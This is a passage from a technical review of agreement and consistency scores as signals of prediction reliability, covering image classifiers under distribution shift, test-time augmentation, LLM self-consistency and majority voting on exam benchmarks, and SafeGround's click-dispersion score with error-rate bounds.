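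They then tried using each score to detect changed data, setting the threshold on some corruptions and testing it on others. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on shifted and unshifted data, so guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.94 for maximum softmax probability and 0.91 for the margin, but only 0.72 for the consistency score. Monitoring without labels can fail much worse than this. In computer network security, *The dashboard says “perfect”* reports that such monitoring rated a completely blind intrusion detector as perfect after a year of changes in traffic.

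Consistency on clean pictures also did not show which networks would handle damaged ones best. Among 13 networks, accuracy on clean pictures predicted the ranking on unseen corruptions almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99), and consistency added almost nothing to that prediction. Consistency seemed to identify networks that did better on corrupted pictures than their clean accuracy implied, but that correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.19 when one badly trained network was removed.

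A network can also become much more stable without its errors becoming any easier to find. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) measured how small a change to a picture's pixels could flip its label. In an ordinary network, the median change was about five times as large for correct predictions as for wrong ones. Extra training against misleading images raised this median to nearly four times its original value for correct predictions and about three times for wrong ones, but the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions barely moved, from 0.829 to 0.825. The second network would look far more dependable than the first if they were judged by average stability.

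Pictures from new categories gave a similar result to the pooled corruptions. Kalita and Singh mixed CIFAR-10 pictures with photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The consistency score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.890 for maximum softmax probability. With pictures from CIFAR-100, which look more like those in CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.844 and 0.853. A version that used only the noise perturbation beat the baseline on house numbers, at 0.910, but not on CIFAR-100, and Kalita and Singh had not predicted the house-number result.

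Agreement scores can detect images altered to fool a classifier, but they fail when the attacker also optimises the image to keep the prediction stable across perturbed versions.

### Stable errors on retinal scans

The most striking mismatch between agreement and accuracy occurred on undamaged images from OCTMNIST, a collection of small retinal scans. The scans fall into four classes: normal retinas, abnormal growth of blood vessels, swelling caused by diabetes, and drusen, which are small deposits under the retina. Four convolutional networks with frozen main layers classified about 63% of the test scans correctly, but their mean consistency was about 0.93.

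Many of the wrong predictions must have been stable. ResNet-18, one of the four models, was wrong on 37.1% of scans, and the views changed its label 8.7% of the time. Even if only wrong predictions changed, they would still have kept their label on about 77% of views. Leaving out the rotation, which didn't alter these small scans, lowers ResNet-18's mean consistency only from 0.930 to about 0.916.

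Kalita and Singh tested whether pretraining on ordinary photographs caused the networks' consistency-accuracy gap (accuracy minus mean consistency). The gap was −0.301 for the frozen ResNet-18, and training its final layer for longer made no improvement. Training all its layers on retinal scans raised accuracy to 74.2% and narrowed the gap to −0.156. A ResNet-18 trained only on retinal scans still had a gap of −0.206. Earlier in that network's training, when its accuracy was close to the frozen network's, its gap was −0.331, slightly wider than the frozen network's. Pretraining on ordinary photographs therefore can't fully explain the gap.

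Class frequencies are part of the explanation. Nearly half of the training scans were normal and only 8% showed drusen, while the test set had equal numbers from each class. A classifier trained on these scans learns that normal retinas are 5.9 times as common as retinas with drusen. It answers "drusen" instead of "normal" only if the evidence in the scan favours drusen by more than that factor. If the evidence favours drusen by a factor of 3, the classifier answers "normal", at odds of about 2 to 1, and repeats that answer on every view where the factor stays below 5.9. This is sensible where drusen is rare, but where drusen is common it produces errors that persist across views.

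The frozen ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other predictions. Missing 88% of drusen scans lowers accuracy by 7 points if they make up 8% of the data, but by 22 points if they make up 25%. Each scan's agreement score is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common the condition is, so it can't be used to detect this kind of shift. On a validation set with the same class frequencies as the training data, the gap shrank from −0.301 to −0.128 for the frozen ResNet-18, and from −0.156 to −0.021 for the version with all layers retrained.

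### Correcting for class frequencies

A user who knows both sets of frequencies can correct the predictions without retraining. For each class, the correction adds the logarithm of its test frequency, minus the logarithm of its training frequency, to the raw score. This is equivalent to multiplying each probability by the ratio of the two frequencies and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The last two columns of the table apply this to an invented scan:

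| Class | Training frequency | Test frequency | Ratio | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47.2% | 25% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Abnormal blood vessels | 34.4% | 25% | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic swelling | 10.5% | 25% | 2.38 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Drusen | 8.0% | 25% | 3.13 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The label changes from "normal" to "drusen", although the evidence in the scan is the same. Over 33 runs with convolutional networks, the correction narrowed the average gap by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162, and raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. That rise alone adds nearly 10 points to overall accuracy if the classes are the same size and the others don't lose any accuracy.

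A hospital using a model on new patients often won't know the new frequencies. Kalita and Singh also estimated them from unlabelled scans with a standard method called expectation-maximisation, which corrects the predictions using a first guess at the frequencies, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats. This narrowed the gap by only about 15%, to −0.224. Poor calibration is a likely reason, since the method treats the classifier's probabilities as accurate, and the frozen networks had calibration errors of 0.115 to 0.135. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), such estimates got worse as calibration did, but they stayed much closer to the true frequencies than the uncorrected frequencies were.

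To check that class frequencies can cause stable errors, Kalita and Singh created the same shift on CIFAR-10. They removed most of the bird and cat pictures from the training data of a frozen ResNet-18's final layer, then tested it on equal numbers from all ten classes:

| Bird and cat pictures kept for training | Accuracy | Birds and cats recognised | Label stability on birds and cats | Gap | Gap after correction |
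|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.3% | 77% | 0.87 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| 10% | 82.1% | 48% | 0.81 | −0.101 | −0.070 |
| 2% | 74.9% | 9% | 0.82 | −0.175 | −0.083 |

With 2% of the pictures kept, the classifier mislabelled 91% of birds and cats, but its labels for them were almost as stable as before. The correction removed about 80% of the widening. It left more unexplained on the retinal scans. The frozen networks had gaps of roughly −0.10 to −0.13 even on the validation scans, where class frequencies had not changed. Kalita and Singh don't explain the remainder.

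### When the views are themselves a shift

Perturbations can push an image outside what a classifier knows, even when a person would still give it the same label. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) tested test-time augmentation on three sets of medical images, each only 28 pixels wide. The models had learned from unaltered images. The views combined flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, changes of brightness and contrast, and blur. The table gives accuracy for a single run, then for the average over 50 views:

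| Model | Bowel tissue | Skin lesions | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51.3%, then 46.0% | 67.3%, then 66.9% | 74.7%, then 67.1% |
| Small fully connected network | 50.4%, then 49.9% | 68.4%, then 68.4% | 79.5%, then 70.7% |
| Small convolutional network | 88.1%, then 59.6% | 75.7%, then 73.2% | 94.5%, then 79.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0%, then 55.4% | 74.2%, then 75.8% | 95.7%, then 85.7% |

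Averaging lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations. Three of those drops were smaller than one percentage point and could be due to chance, but most of the drops on tissue and blood cells were far too large to be chance.

Averaging more views recovered only part of the loss. With a single altered view in place of the original, ResNet-18 lost up to 43 points on tissue, and with 50 views it still lost 31.6. Averaging cancels differences between views but can't remove a fault they share. When there was one altered view, including the original image cut the small convolutional network's loss on tissue from 37.0 to 8.6 points. The benefit faded with ten or more altered views because they dominated the average.

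Medeiros attributes much of the damage to batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values using averages recorded during training. Those averages no longer fit when the inputs look different. Updating the recorded averages on altered images reduced ResNet-18's loss on blood cells to 1.3 points, compared with 7.2 when the average merely included the original image, but it made results on tissue worse. Batch normalisation can't be the only cause, because the two simpler models don't use it and still lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells. The small size of the images probably matters too, since rotating or cropping an image 28 pixels wide changes a large share of its pixels. Changing only brightness, contrast and sharpness did less harm.

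The study measured accuracy, but its results also imply that an agreement score based on these altered images would mark many correct predictions as unreliable. ResNet-18 was right on 87% of the original tissue images and about 44% of the altered ones, so at least about half of its correct predictions must have changed when the images were altered.

*Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?* (2026) gives a formula that shows how accurate a view has to be. For two classes and one extra view, it amounts to

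change in error = (*a* − *a*′)/2 − *d*/4

where *a* is accuracy on the original images, *a*′ is accuracy on the views, and *d* is the share of images on which the two labels differ. Suppose the original is right 90% of the time. If the view is right 88% of the time and the labels differ on 10% of images, the error falls by 1.5 points. If the view is right only 80% of the time and the labels differ on 14%, the error rises by 1.5 points. Averaging helps only when the disagreement exceeds twice the loss of accuracy. The formula is also generous, because it counts a tie between the two labels as a quarter of an error. If a coin toss settled ties, averaging two bare labels could never beat the better one.

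*Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) found benefits from averaging predictions over perturbed copies of each image. It used a method that returns a set of possible labels instead of one. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, averaging made the sets smaller without leaving out the right label more often. On ImageNet, a wider range of perturbations usually helped more, even though many of them were not used to train the classifier. Unfamiliar perturbations are therefore not always harmful, at least on larger photographs.

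In *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, averaging over six views also helped an eye disease classifier. It raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on familiar data, and it improved results on 3,907 photographs from other sources. But even with averaging and colour correction, the classifier found only 39.6% of the diabetic retinopathy cases in those photographs.

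### Changing the style and keeping the content

Agreement has produced better results under shift when the perturbations act inside the network. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied models that keep updating themselves on unlabelled data during use. Many such models train themselves to be more certain of their own predictions, which makes them overconfident. In one test on noisy pictures, this tripled the calibration error. Kalita and Singh found that agreement added the most information in this kind of situation.

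The method separates an image's style, such as its colour and texture, from its content. It takes the values that the network's first layer computes, and treats their mean and standard deviation in each channel as the style. It then has three steps:

1. Add random noise to the means and standard deviations to make 20 variants with different styles, and record the share that keep the original label, *s*.
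2. Distort the content instead, leaving the style as it was, and record the share of these variants that keep the label, *c*.
3. Compute the confidence as *s* × (1 − *c*).

Confidence is higher when more style variants keep the original label and lower when more content variants keep it. For example, if 18 of 20 style variants keep the label "truck" and 16 of 20 content variants lose it, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If only 4 content variants lose the label, the confidence falls to 0.18, because the model would probably have answered "truck" whatever the picture showed.

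Nam and colleagues compared this with four other calibration methods on the strongest level of 15 corruptions, using several networks and ways of updating them. The table gives the average calibration error in percentage points, with the best of the four alternatives beside it:

| Pictures | One corruption at a time: style method | Best alternative | Changing corruptions: style method | Best alternative |
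|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 7.1 | 15.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.8 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 12.4 |
| ImageNet | 10.7 | 14.8 | 8.4 | 10.9 |

The method succeeds under particular conditions:

- **The variants must preserve the content.** When Nam and colleagues built variants by adding noise to the content instead of the style, the calibration error was more than four times as high.
- **The changes must come early in the network.** Changing the style in any of the first three blocks of layers worked about equally well, but the fourth gave much larger errors, probably because later layers represent more of the content.
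- **The model must still base its answers on content.** Repeated updating can make a model collapse, so that it responds mainly to style. The factor 1 − *c* lowers confidence in such cases and reduced the calibration error with every updating method, but it can't repair the model.

The method also requires access to the network's first layer, so it can't be used on closed systems. Five variants brought the average calibration error below 10 points, and more variants reduced it further.

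These results measure calibration, not discrimination, so they don't contradict the corruption tests. For one updated model that was right on only 19.4% of CIFAR-100 pictures, giving every prediction a confidence of 19% would have produced a lower calibration error than the style method's 5.6 points. Nam and colleagues don't report how well their score ranks correct predictions above errors. They also tested corruptions, not changes in class frequencies. A classifier that calls too many retinas normal could keep doing so in every style, and whether the content check would lower its confidence is untested.

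## What happens when language models face harder questions?

The stable errors on retinal scans came partly from a change in class frequencies. Language models also make stable errors on ordinary exam questions, without such a change. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured how common these errors are on financial questions.

They took 200 questions from each of four sets: Level 1 and Level 2 of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, the Chartered Market Technician exam, and FinQA, which asks for numbers calculated from financial tables. They used ten kinds of perturbation. Besides reordering options, paraphrasing, translating and negating, they relabelled the options, reworded the wrong ones, and added true background or irrelevant text. Each kind produced three variants of a question. GPT 5.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 then answered the original and the variants, and each such set of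 answers counts as one observation. There were 23,170 observations:

| Agreement score | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

An answer with low agreement was nearly six times as likely to be wrong as one with high agreement. A firm that accepted only the high-agreement answers would keep 90% of them and cut its error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But it would still accept 60% of all the wrong answers, and about two-thirds of the answers it rejected would be right.

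Agreement was high for 92.5% of right answers and 60.2% of wrong ones. Scoring agreement only as high or not high gives an AUROC of 0.66.

Zhang and colleagues give two further reasons to think that these errors are deeply fixed, but both are weaker than they look. The first is that the share of consistent errors hardly changes as the threshold rises from 0.6 to 1. But the agreement score is based on entropy, and with four multiple-choice answers it can take only a few values. It is 1 if all four match, and the next highest value is 0.59, when three match. Every threshold from 0.6 to 1 therefore selects the same multiple-choice answers.

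The other reason is that 77.7% of the consistent errors, or 942 of 1,213, were identical in every variant. The three multiple-choice sets had 248, 317 and 377 consistent errors, which also add up to 942, and FinQA had the remaining 271. So it seems that all the multiple-choice errors were identical, as a threshold of 0.8 requires, and that none of the free-form FinQA errors counted as identical, perhaps because of differences in rounding or formatting. If so, the 77.7% is only the share of consistent errors that came from multiple-choice questions.

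### Are errors on harder questions more stable?

The share of errors with high agreement differs a lot between the four sets. The error rates below are calculated from the percentages and counts that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Question set | Error rate | Errors | Errors with high agreement | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 7.9% | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 | 8.9% | 542 | 317 | 58% |
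| Chartered Market Technician | 9.1% | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA | 9.0% | 327 | 271 | 83% |

CFA Levels 1 and 2 give the cleanest comparison because they share a subject and a format. Errors were more stable at Level 2, but the models' error rate was only one percentage point higher there, so Level 2 was barely harder for them. The difference in stability may also be partly due to chance. Each set has only 200 questions, and Level 1 has about 33 observations per question, so 16 questions that a model always got wrong could account for all 515 errors there. A few unusual questions could therefore change the share of stable errors by several points.

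FinQA stands out more, but it differs from the others in several ways. Its answers are numbers, its questions depend on tables, and perturbations such as reordering the options can't apply to it. The scoring must differ too, since answers that don't count as identical still reached 0.8. Guessing can't explain its stable errors, because two guesses at a number almost never match. A model could produce them by reading the wrong row of a table each time. A mistake in the answer key would also produce them, since a model that is right will repeat its answer on every variant. Ding found a science question of this kind, where models consistently gave an answer that differed from the listed key.

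Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty more directly in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, defining it as the share of other models that fail a problem. They took 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, rewrote each one in seven ways, and measured agreement as the share of the 21 pairs of answers that matched. On one problem about complex numbers, Qwen3-8B answered A three times and E twice, and gave no readable answer to the other two versions. Three pairs matched on A and one on E, so agreement was 4/21, or 0.19.

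Models usually disagreed with themselves more on harder problems, with rank correlations between disagreement and difficulty of 0.56 and 0.53 on the two collections. The length of a model's solution correlated with difficulty about as strongly, at 0.49 and 0.57, and measuring it takes only one run.

The link between agreement and difficulty also held among problems the model got right (0.55 and 0.42). Agreement therefore partly measures how hard a question is, and a user who relies on it will tend to reject right answers to hard questions. Qwen3-8B's original answer to the complex-number problem, E, was correct.

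Another example from Bao and colleagues shows the opposite failure, a wrong answer with a perfect agreement score. Asked for (x + 2)² when √(x + 2) = 2, Qwen3-8B chose the wrong option on the original question and the right one on all seven rewritten versions. The score was perfect because it compared the seven rewritten versions' answers only with one another. Comparing them with the original answer would have given a score of zero, and a majority vote would have corrected the mistake.

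### Errors that two models share

A second model can help catch consistent errors only if it fails on different questions. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 items that both answered. Both models made a consistent error on 159 of these items, 3.5 times the 44.9 expected if they failed independently.

The true excess is probably larger. An expected count of 44.9 implies an error rate of about 10% for each model, so it seems to cover errors of every kind, and the two models shared 282 such errors. If each model was wrong on about 440 items, the other was also wrong on nearly two thirds of them. Comparing the two models' answers could then expose the remaining third, and any shared errors where their answers differed.

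The excess could arise without a common bias, because some questions are hard for every model, and two unrelated models would fail together on those more often than their average error rates imply. Ding's comparison is more informative because it includes which wrong answer each model chose. On 46 graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Chance would give about five, after allowing for each model's tendency to favour certain letters. The figure was 10 of 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It was 6 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.7, which could be chance.

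Even so, a second model catches some stable errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied cases where a model gives the same wrong response every time, and found that these errors often differ between models. A detector that also used a second model's internal states detected these errors much better in all three model families tested. This is compatible with the finance results, because two models can share far more errors than chance predicts and still differ on many others.

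### Asking the same question many times

The remaining studies mostly use resampling, which can't show how a model would react to a different wording of the question.

Ding's July 2026 audit is the largest of these studies. In a graduate course, 53 participants drew 50 answers per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1, 265,000 in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Agreement is the share of the 50 answers that match the most common one.

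In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, agreement had a positive rank correlation with whether the most common answer was right. None of these correlations exceeded 0.6. They ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on the science questions and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The table shows what this means for someone who trusts science answers with at least 80% agreement:

| Model | Wrong overall | Answers with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
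|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason in steps | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

With high agreement, error rates were 10 to 14 points lower for the smaller models but only 4 points lower for the largest. GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers across perturbed inputs more often than GPT-4.1 mini did but was no more accurate, so high agreement was a weaker sign that its answer was correct.

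Some of this agreement came from the position of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 science questions and sampled again. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content under every order on only 35% of the questions. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the sample is too small to be sure of the size of the drop. Reordering the options is a perturbation that directly exposes a preference for certain positions, which resampling can't reveal because the options never move.

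These are older models without reasoning training. The participants also wrote their own prompts and didn't record exact model versions. A small follow-up with newer Claude models gave mixed results. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was 0.74, and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 gave more consistent answers, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) observed a similar pattern with another kind of consistency. They asked ten models to produce something, such as an example of a medical concept, and then to judge whether their own output fitted the concept. The models whose judgments matched their output more often also repeated more of a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Ten models is a small sample, but the result is another reason not to choose a model for its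 consistency alone.

### When voting makes an answer worse

Many systems go beyond measuring agreement and return the most common answer. In August 2026, Bahuguna tested this in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, using two small models on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and drawing at least 64 answers to each. For each question, he compared the chance that a single answer is right with the chance that the most common of 64 answers is right. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, but average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

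Both results can hold because voting makes a model's most common answer even more common. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A vote among 64 answers will then almost never be right. On another question, the model is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other three options, so a vote will nearly always be right. If a test has two questions of the first kind for each one of the second, voting lowers accuracy on two thirds of the questions but hardly changes the average.

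The headline figure is therefore largely due to low accuracy. After voting, Qwen was still wrong on about 63% of the questions, and voting did harm on nearly all of those where a single answer had some chance of being right. Voting would do far less harm with a model whose most common answer is usually right.

High agreement was weak evidence that an answer was right. When at least three quarters of Qwen's answers matched, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% when fewer than half matched. For Llama the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%, a difference well within chance. Bahuguna also tried a rule that draws eight answers, accepts the most common one if it has at least 75% support, and otherwise takes a vote among 64 answers. The rule was no more accurate than always voting with 64, though it used about a third fewer answers.

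In the first version of the paper, Bahuguna blamed overconfidence in general, writing that "confidence on these problems does not indicate correctness". He withdrew that sentence after measuring the odds Qwen gave its chosen option over the next most likely one when it answered. Across the whole benchmark, these odds exceeded about 22,000 to 1 for 82% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, so they carry some information about correctness. But they did not detectably differ among different answers to the same question, which are what a vote has to choose between. This explains why the model's probabilities don't improve a vote, but Bahuguna leaves open why agreement did so badly.

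Lucky guesses may explain part of it. Althoubi points out that no score based on a model's own output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. If a model has accuracy *a* on questions where guessing succeeds with probability *c*, and it guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know the answer, then it knows a share

*K* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

of the answers. A perfect score would rank all the known answers above the errors, but could only tie the lucky guesses with them. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

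*K*/*a* + ½ × (1 − *K*)*c*/*a*

With voting, Llama had an accuracy of 31.3% on four-option questions. If it answered some questions reliably and guessed uniformly on the rest, it would answer only 8.4% reliably, about 73% of its right answers would be luck, and no score could have an AUROC above 0.63. For Qwen, the limit would be 0.71. But uniform guessing can't produce strong agreement on a wrong answer, and nearly half of Qwen's high-agreement answers were wrong, so errors that persist across perturbed inputs must also play a part.

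Agreement can rank answers well but still fail to correct them through voting, because the replacement may also be wrong. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) separates three uses of agreement: ranking answers, withholding doubtful ones, and replacing them with better ones. In one test with a small model, Sethi reworded each prompt three ways and replaced any answer that fewer than half of the rewordings reproduced. Agreement ranked the answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990, but the method changed no task outcomes and used more than four times as many model calls.

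### Reasoning and repeated mistakes

Better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes tend to be stable. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that inconsistent errors become much rarer as models grow, while errors that a model repeats every time stay about as common or increase.

Reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi's September 2026 study tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, with reasoning switched on and off. He drew eight answers per problem on five benchmarks and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if a model gives the wrong answers 12, 12, 12, 7 and 9, three of the ten possible pairs match, so the value is 0.3.

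Reasoning raised this value in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of 500 mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. To check whether this was because a reasoning model fails only on harder problems, which might attract more uniform mistakes, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. One comparison had too few such problems to use, but reasoning still raised the value in the other nine.

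Reasoning made models repeat their mistakes more, but it also prevented many errors, so the two effects on voting roughly cancelled out. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, and voting can go wrong mainly on these problems.

Althoubi suggests that this concentration of errors explains what Bahuguna left unexplained. It can't be the whole explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model.

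### Where wrong agreement comes from

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to separate the possible sources of agreement on wrong answers. They asked how much agreement would remain if a model had a fixed probability of choosing each answer to a question and drew every answer independently. If a model chooses a particular wrong option 70% of the time, about 35 of 50 independent answers will agree on it.

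For each question, they estimated the model's preferences from some batches of answers, simulated new votes with those preferences held fixed, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in a batch they had set aside. They looked only at batches where the most common answer was wrong. For the GPT-4.1 models in Ding's data, the simulated votes reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open-weight models that they sampled themselves, the simulated votes reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both benchmarks.

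The second result is roughly what one would expect. Answers drawn separately from the same model, with the same prompt and settings, are independent draws from one set of probabilities. The GPT-4.1 answers came from many people using different prompts, so those probabilities could differ from batch to batch. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues allowed for such differences, their simulation more than accounted for the missing agreement on AIME. But they can't rule out a real difference between the model families, because they had no GPT-4.1 answers collected under the stricter procedure.

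It is fairly clear that the immediate cause of wrong agreement is the model's strong bias toward a wrong answer to a given question. Drawing more answers only measures that bias more precisely. A perturbation can help if it changes the bias, as reordering the options did for GPT-4.1 mini, but many of the errors in the finance study persisted across every variant. Nobody has established where the biases come from. They might reflect misconceptions in the training data, answer choices designed to mislead, a tendency to pick options in certain positions, or a faulty answer key, and agreement doesn't distinguish between these causes.

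### The case for using agreement

Agreement still ranks answers well on many benchmarks. In Althoubi's tests, it had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on the 500 mathematics problems and 0.81 to 0.89 on the other four sets. It did slightly worse with reasoning on than off, but remained useful in both modes. These tests mix easy and hard problems, which makes ranking easier than in a set of uniformly hard ones.

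Studies differ on whether agreement is a better signal of reliability than a model's own report of its confidence. Across 30 test settings, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found agreement among samples to be the most informative single signal. It separated reliable from unreliable answers about twice as finely as stated confidence did, but took about ten times as much computation. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), agreement with three extra samples was the weakest signal tested, with AUROCs of 0.765 for a DeepSeek model and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet. Asking the models afterwards whether their answers were true gave 0.920 and 0.959. Three samples allow only four levels of agreement, which may explain some of the difference. But all three samples agreed with the original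 answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, and a finer scale might not have exposed those errors.

Agreement can also save computation. Ding's simulation stopped sampling as soon as a consensus formed, which took 60% fewer samples on average than a fixed 50, with the same error rate. For this purpose, agreement only has to show that further samples are unlikely to change the vote, not that the answer is right.

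Agreement across perturbed inputs also works when a provider returns only text, and access to a model's probabilities isn't always an advantage. Althoubi measured how uncertain each model was as it wrote its answer, using the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For a single model, the AUROC of this measure ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 depending on the benchmark. The spread of the eight final answers, which requires only the text, had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 for each of the eight models he tested.

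## How can an agreement score support a decision with a known error rate?

A user turns a score into a decision by choosing a threshold. The system then acts on predictions that score above it and defers the rest to a person or a stronger model. The user needs to know how often the accepted predictions will be wrong, and estimating this error rate requires labelled cases.

The user runs the model on labelled cases, applies the threshold and counts the errors among the accepted predictions. If 3 of 100 are wrong, the observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could easily be higher because the sample is small. The *Clopper–Pearson upper bound* allows for this by giving the highest true error rate at which 3 or fewer errors in 100 would occur at least 5% of the time, which is about 7.6%.

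The calculation is simplest when there are no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none among 59 accepted cases is (1 − *p*)⁵⁹. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/59) = 4.95%

With 58 cases the bound would be 5.03%, so 59 is the smallest number that can support a claim of "below 5%". One error raises the requirement to 93 accepted cases, and two raise it to 124. A claim of "below 1%" requires 299 accepted cases with no errors. Deferred cases don't count, so if a threshold accepts one prediction in five, it takes about 295 labelled cases to get 59 accepted ones.

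### Why searching for a threshold needs a correction

The bound holds for a threshold that the user fixed before looking at the errors. Trying many thresholds and keeping one that passes makes it more likely that the threshold passed by chance.

Suppose a score is useless and the true error rate is just above 5% at every threshold, so none should pass. A threshold that accepts 59 cases passes if there are no errors, which happens 4.8% of the time. A looser threshold accepts 34 more cases and passes if there is at most one error among all 93, which happens 5.0% of the time. Each test alone stays within the 5% allowance for passing wrongly, but the chance that at least one passes is 7.5%. Adding a third threshold, which accepts 124 cases and allows up to two errors, raises that chance to 9.3%.

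There are three common remedies:

- **Split the allowance.** With 20 thresholds, each gets a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly instead of 5%. An error-free threshold then needs 117 accepted cases instead of 59.
- **Fix the order of the tests.** The user starts with a strict threshold, loosens it step by step and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can pass only if the first bad one in the sequence does, and that is a single test at 5%.
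- **Use separate data.** The user searches on one set of labelled cases and calculates the bound on another.

### SafeGround's dispersion score

*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) builds a rule of this kind for clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro, the difficult set of professional software screenshots. The model receives the same screenshot and instruction ten times, at a temperature of 1.0, and the score measures how widely the ten clicks spread. This resampling doesn't test how the model responds to a changed input, but the same threshold rule would work for a score based on views.

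SafeGround divides the screen into squares of 14 pixels and calculates the share of the clicks in each. It drops any square whose share is 30% or less of the fullest square's, and joins neighbouring squares into regions. Each region's score, *S*, is the average share of its squares. Three measures then summarise the regions:

- *Top-candidate ambiguity* compares the two best regions: 1 − (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/*S*₁. It is 1 when they tie.
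- *Informational dispersion* is the entropy of the region scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- *Concentration deficit* is 1 minus the sum of the squared region scores, after converting them to shares of their total.

The combined uncertainty weights the third measure at 0.6 and the others at 0.2 each. The four worked cases in the table assume that each group of clicks falls inside one square and that the squares don't touch.

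| Where the ten clicks land | Ambiguity | Dispersion | Concentration deficit | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| All 10 together | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The last two rows each have only one region left. The ambiguity formula then has a minimum of 0.10, and the table lists dispersion as zero because the dispersion formula would divide by zero.

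The last two rows have the same score because SafeGround drops the stray click. But Wang and colleagues pick the click to act on at random from the samples, rather than always clicking in the main region. In the third row, the system would use the stray click one time in ten, even though the score gives its lowest possible uncertainty. The measures also ignore distance, so a split between two adjacent buttons counts the same as one between opposite corners of the screen.

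The combined score had an AUROC between 0.634 and 0.816 across six models. It beat the average probability of the output tokens for all four models where that probability was available, for example by 0.806 to 0.758 for Holo1.5-3B and by 0.634 to 0.611 for GTA1-7B. None of the three measures was reliable on its own. Ambiguity was the best of them for GTA1-7B, but for GUI-Actor-2VL-7B its AUROC was 0.484, slightly worse than chance.

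The score also depends on the model's sampling temperature. For Holo1.5-3B, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.682, because the clicks then varied too little for their agreement to be very informative.

### SafeGround's threshold and guarantee

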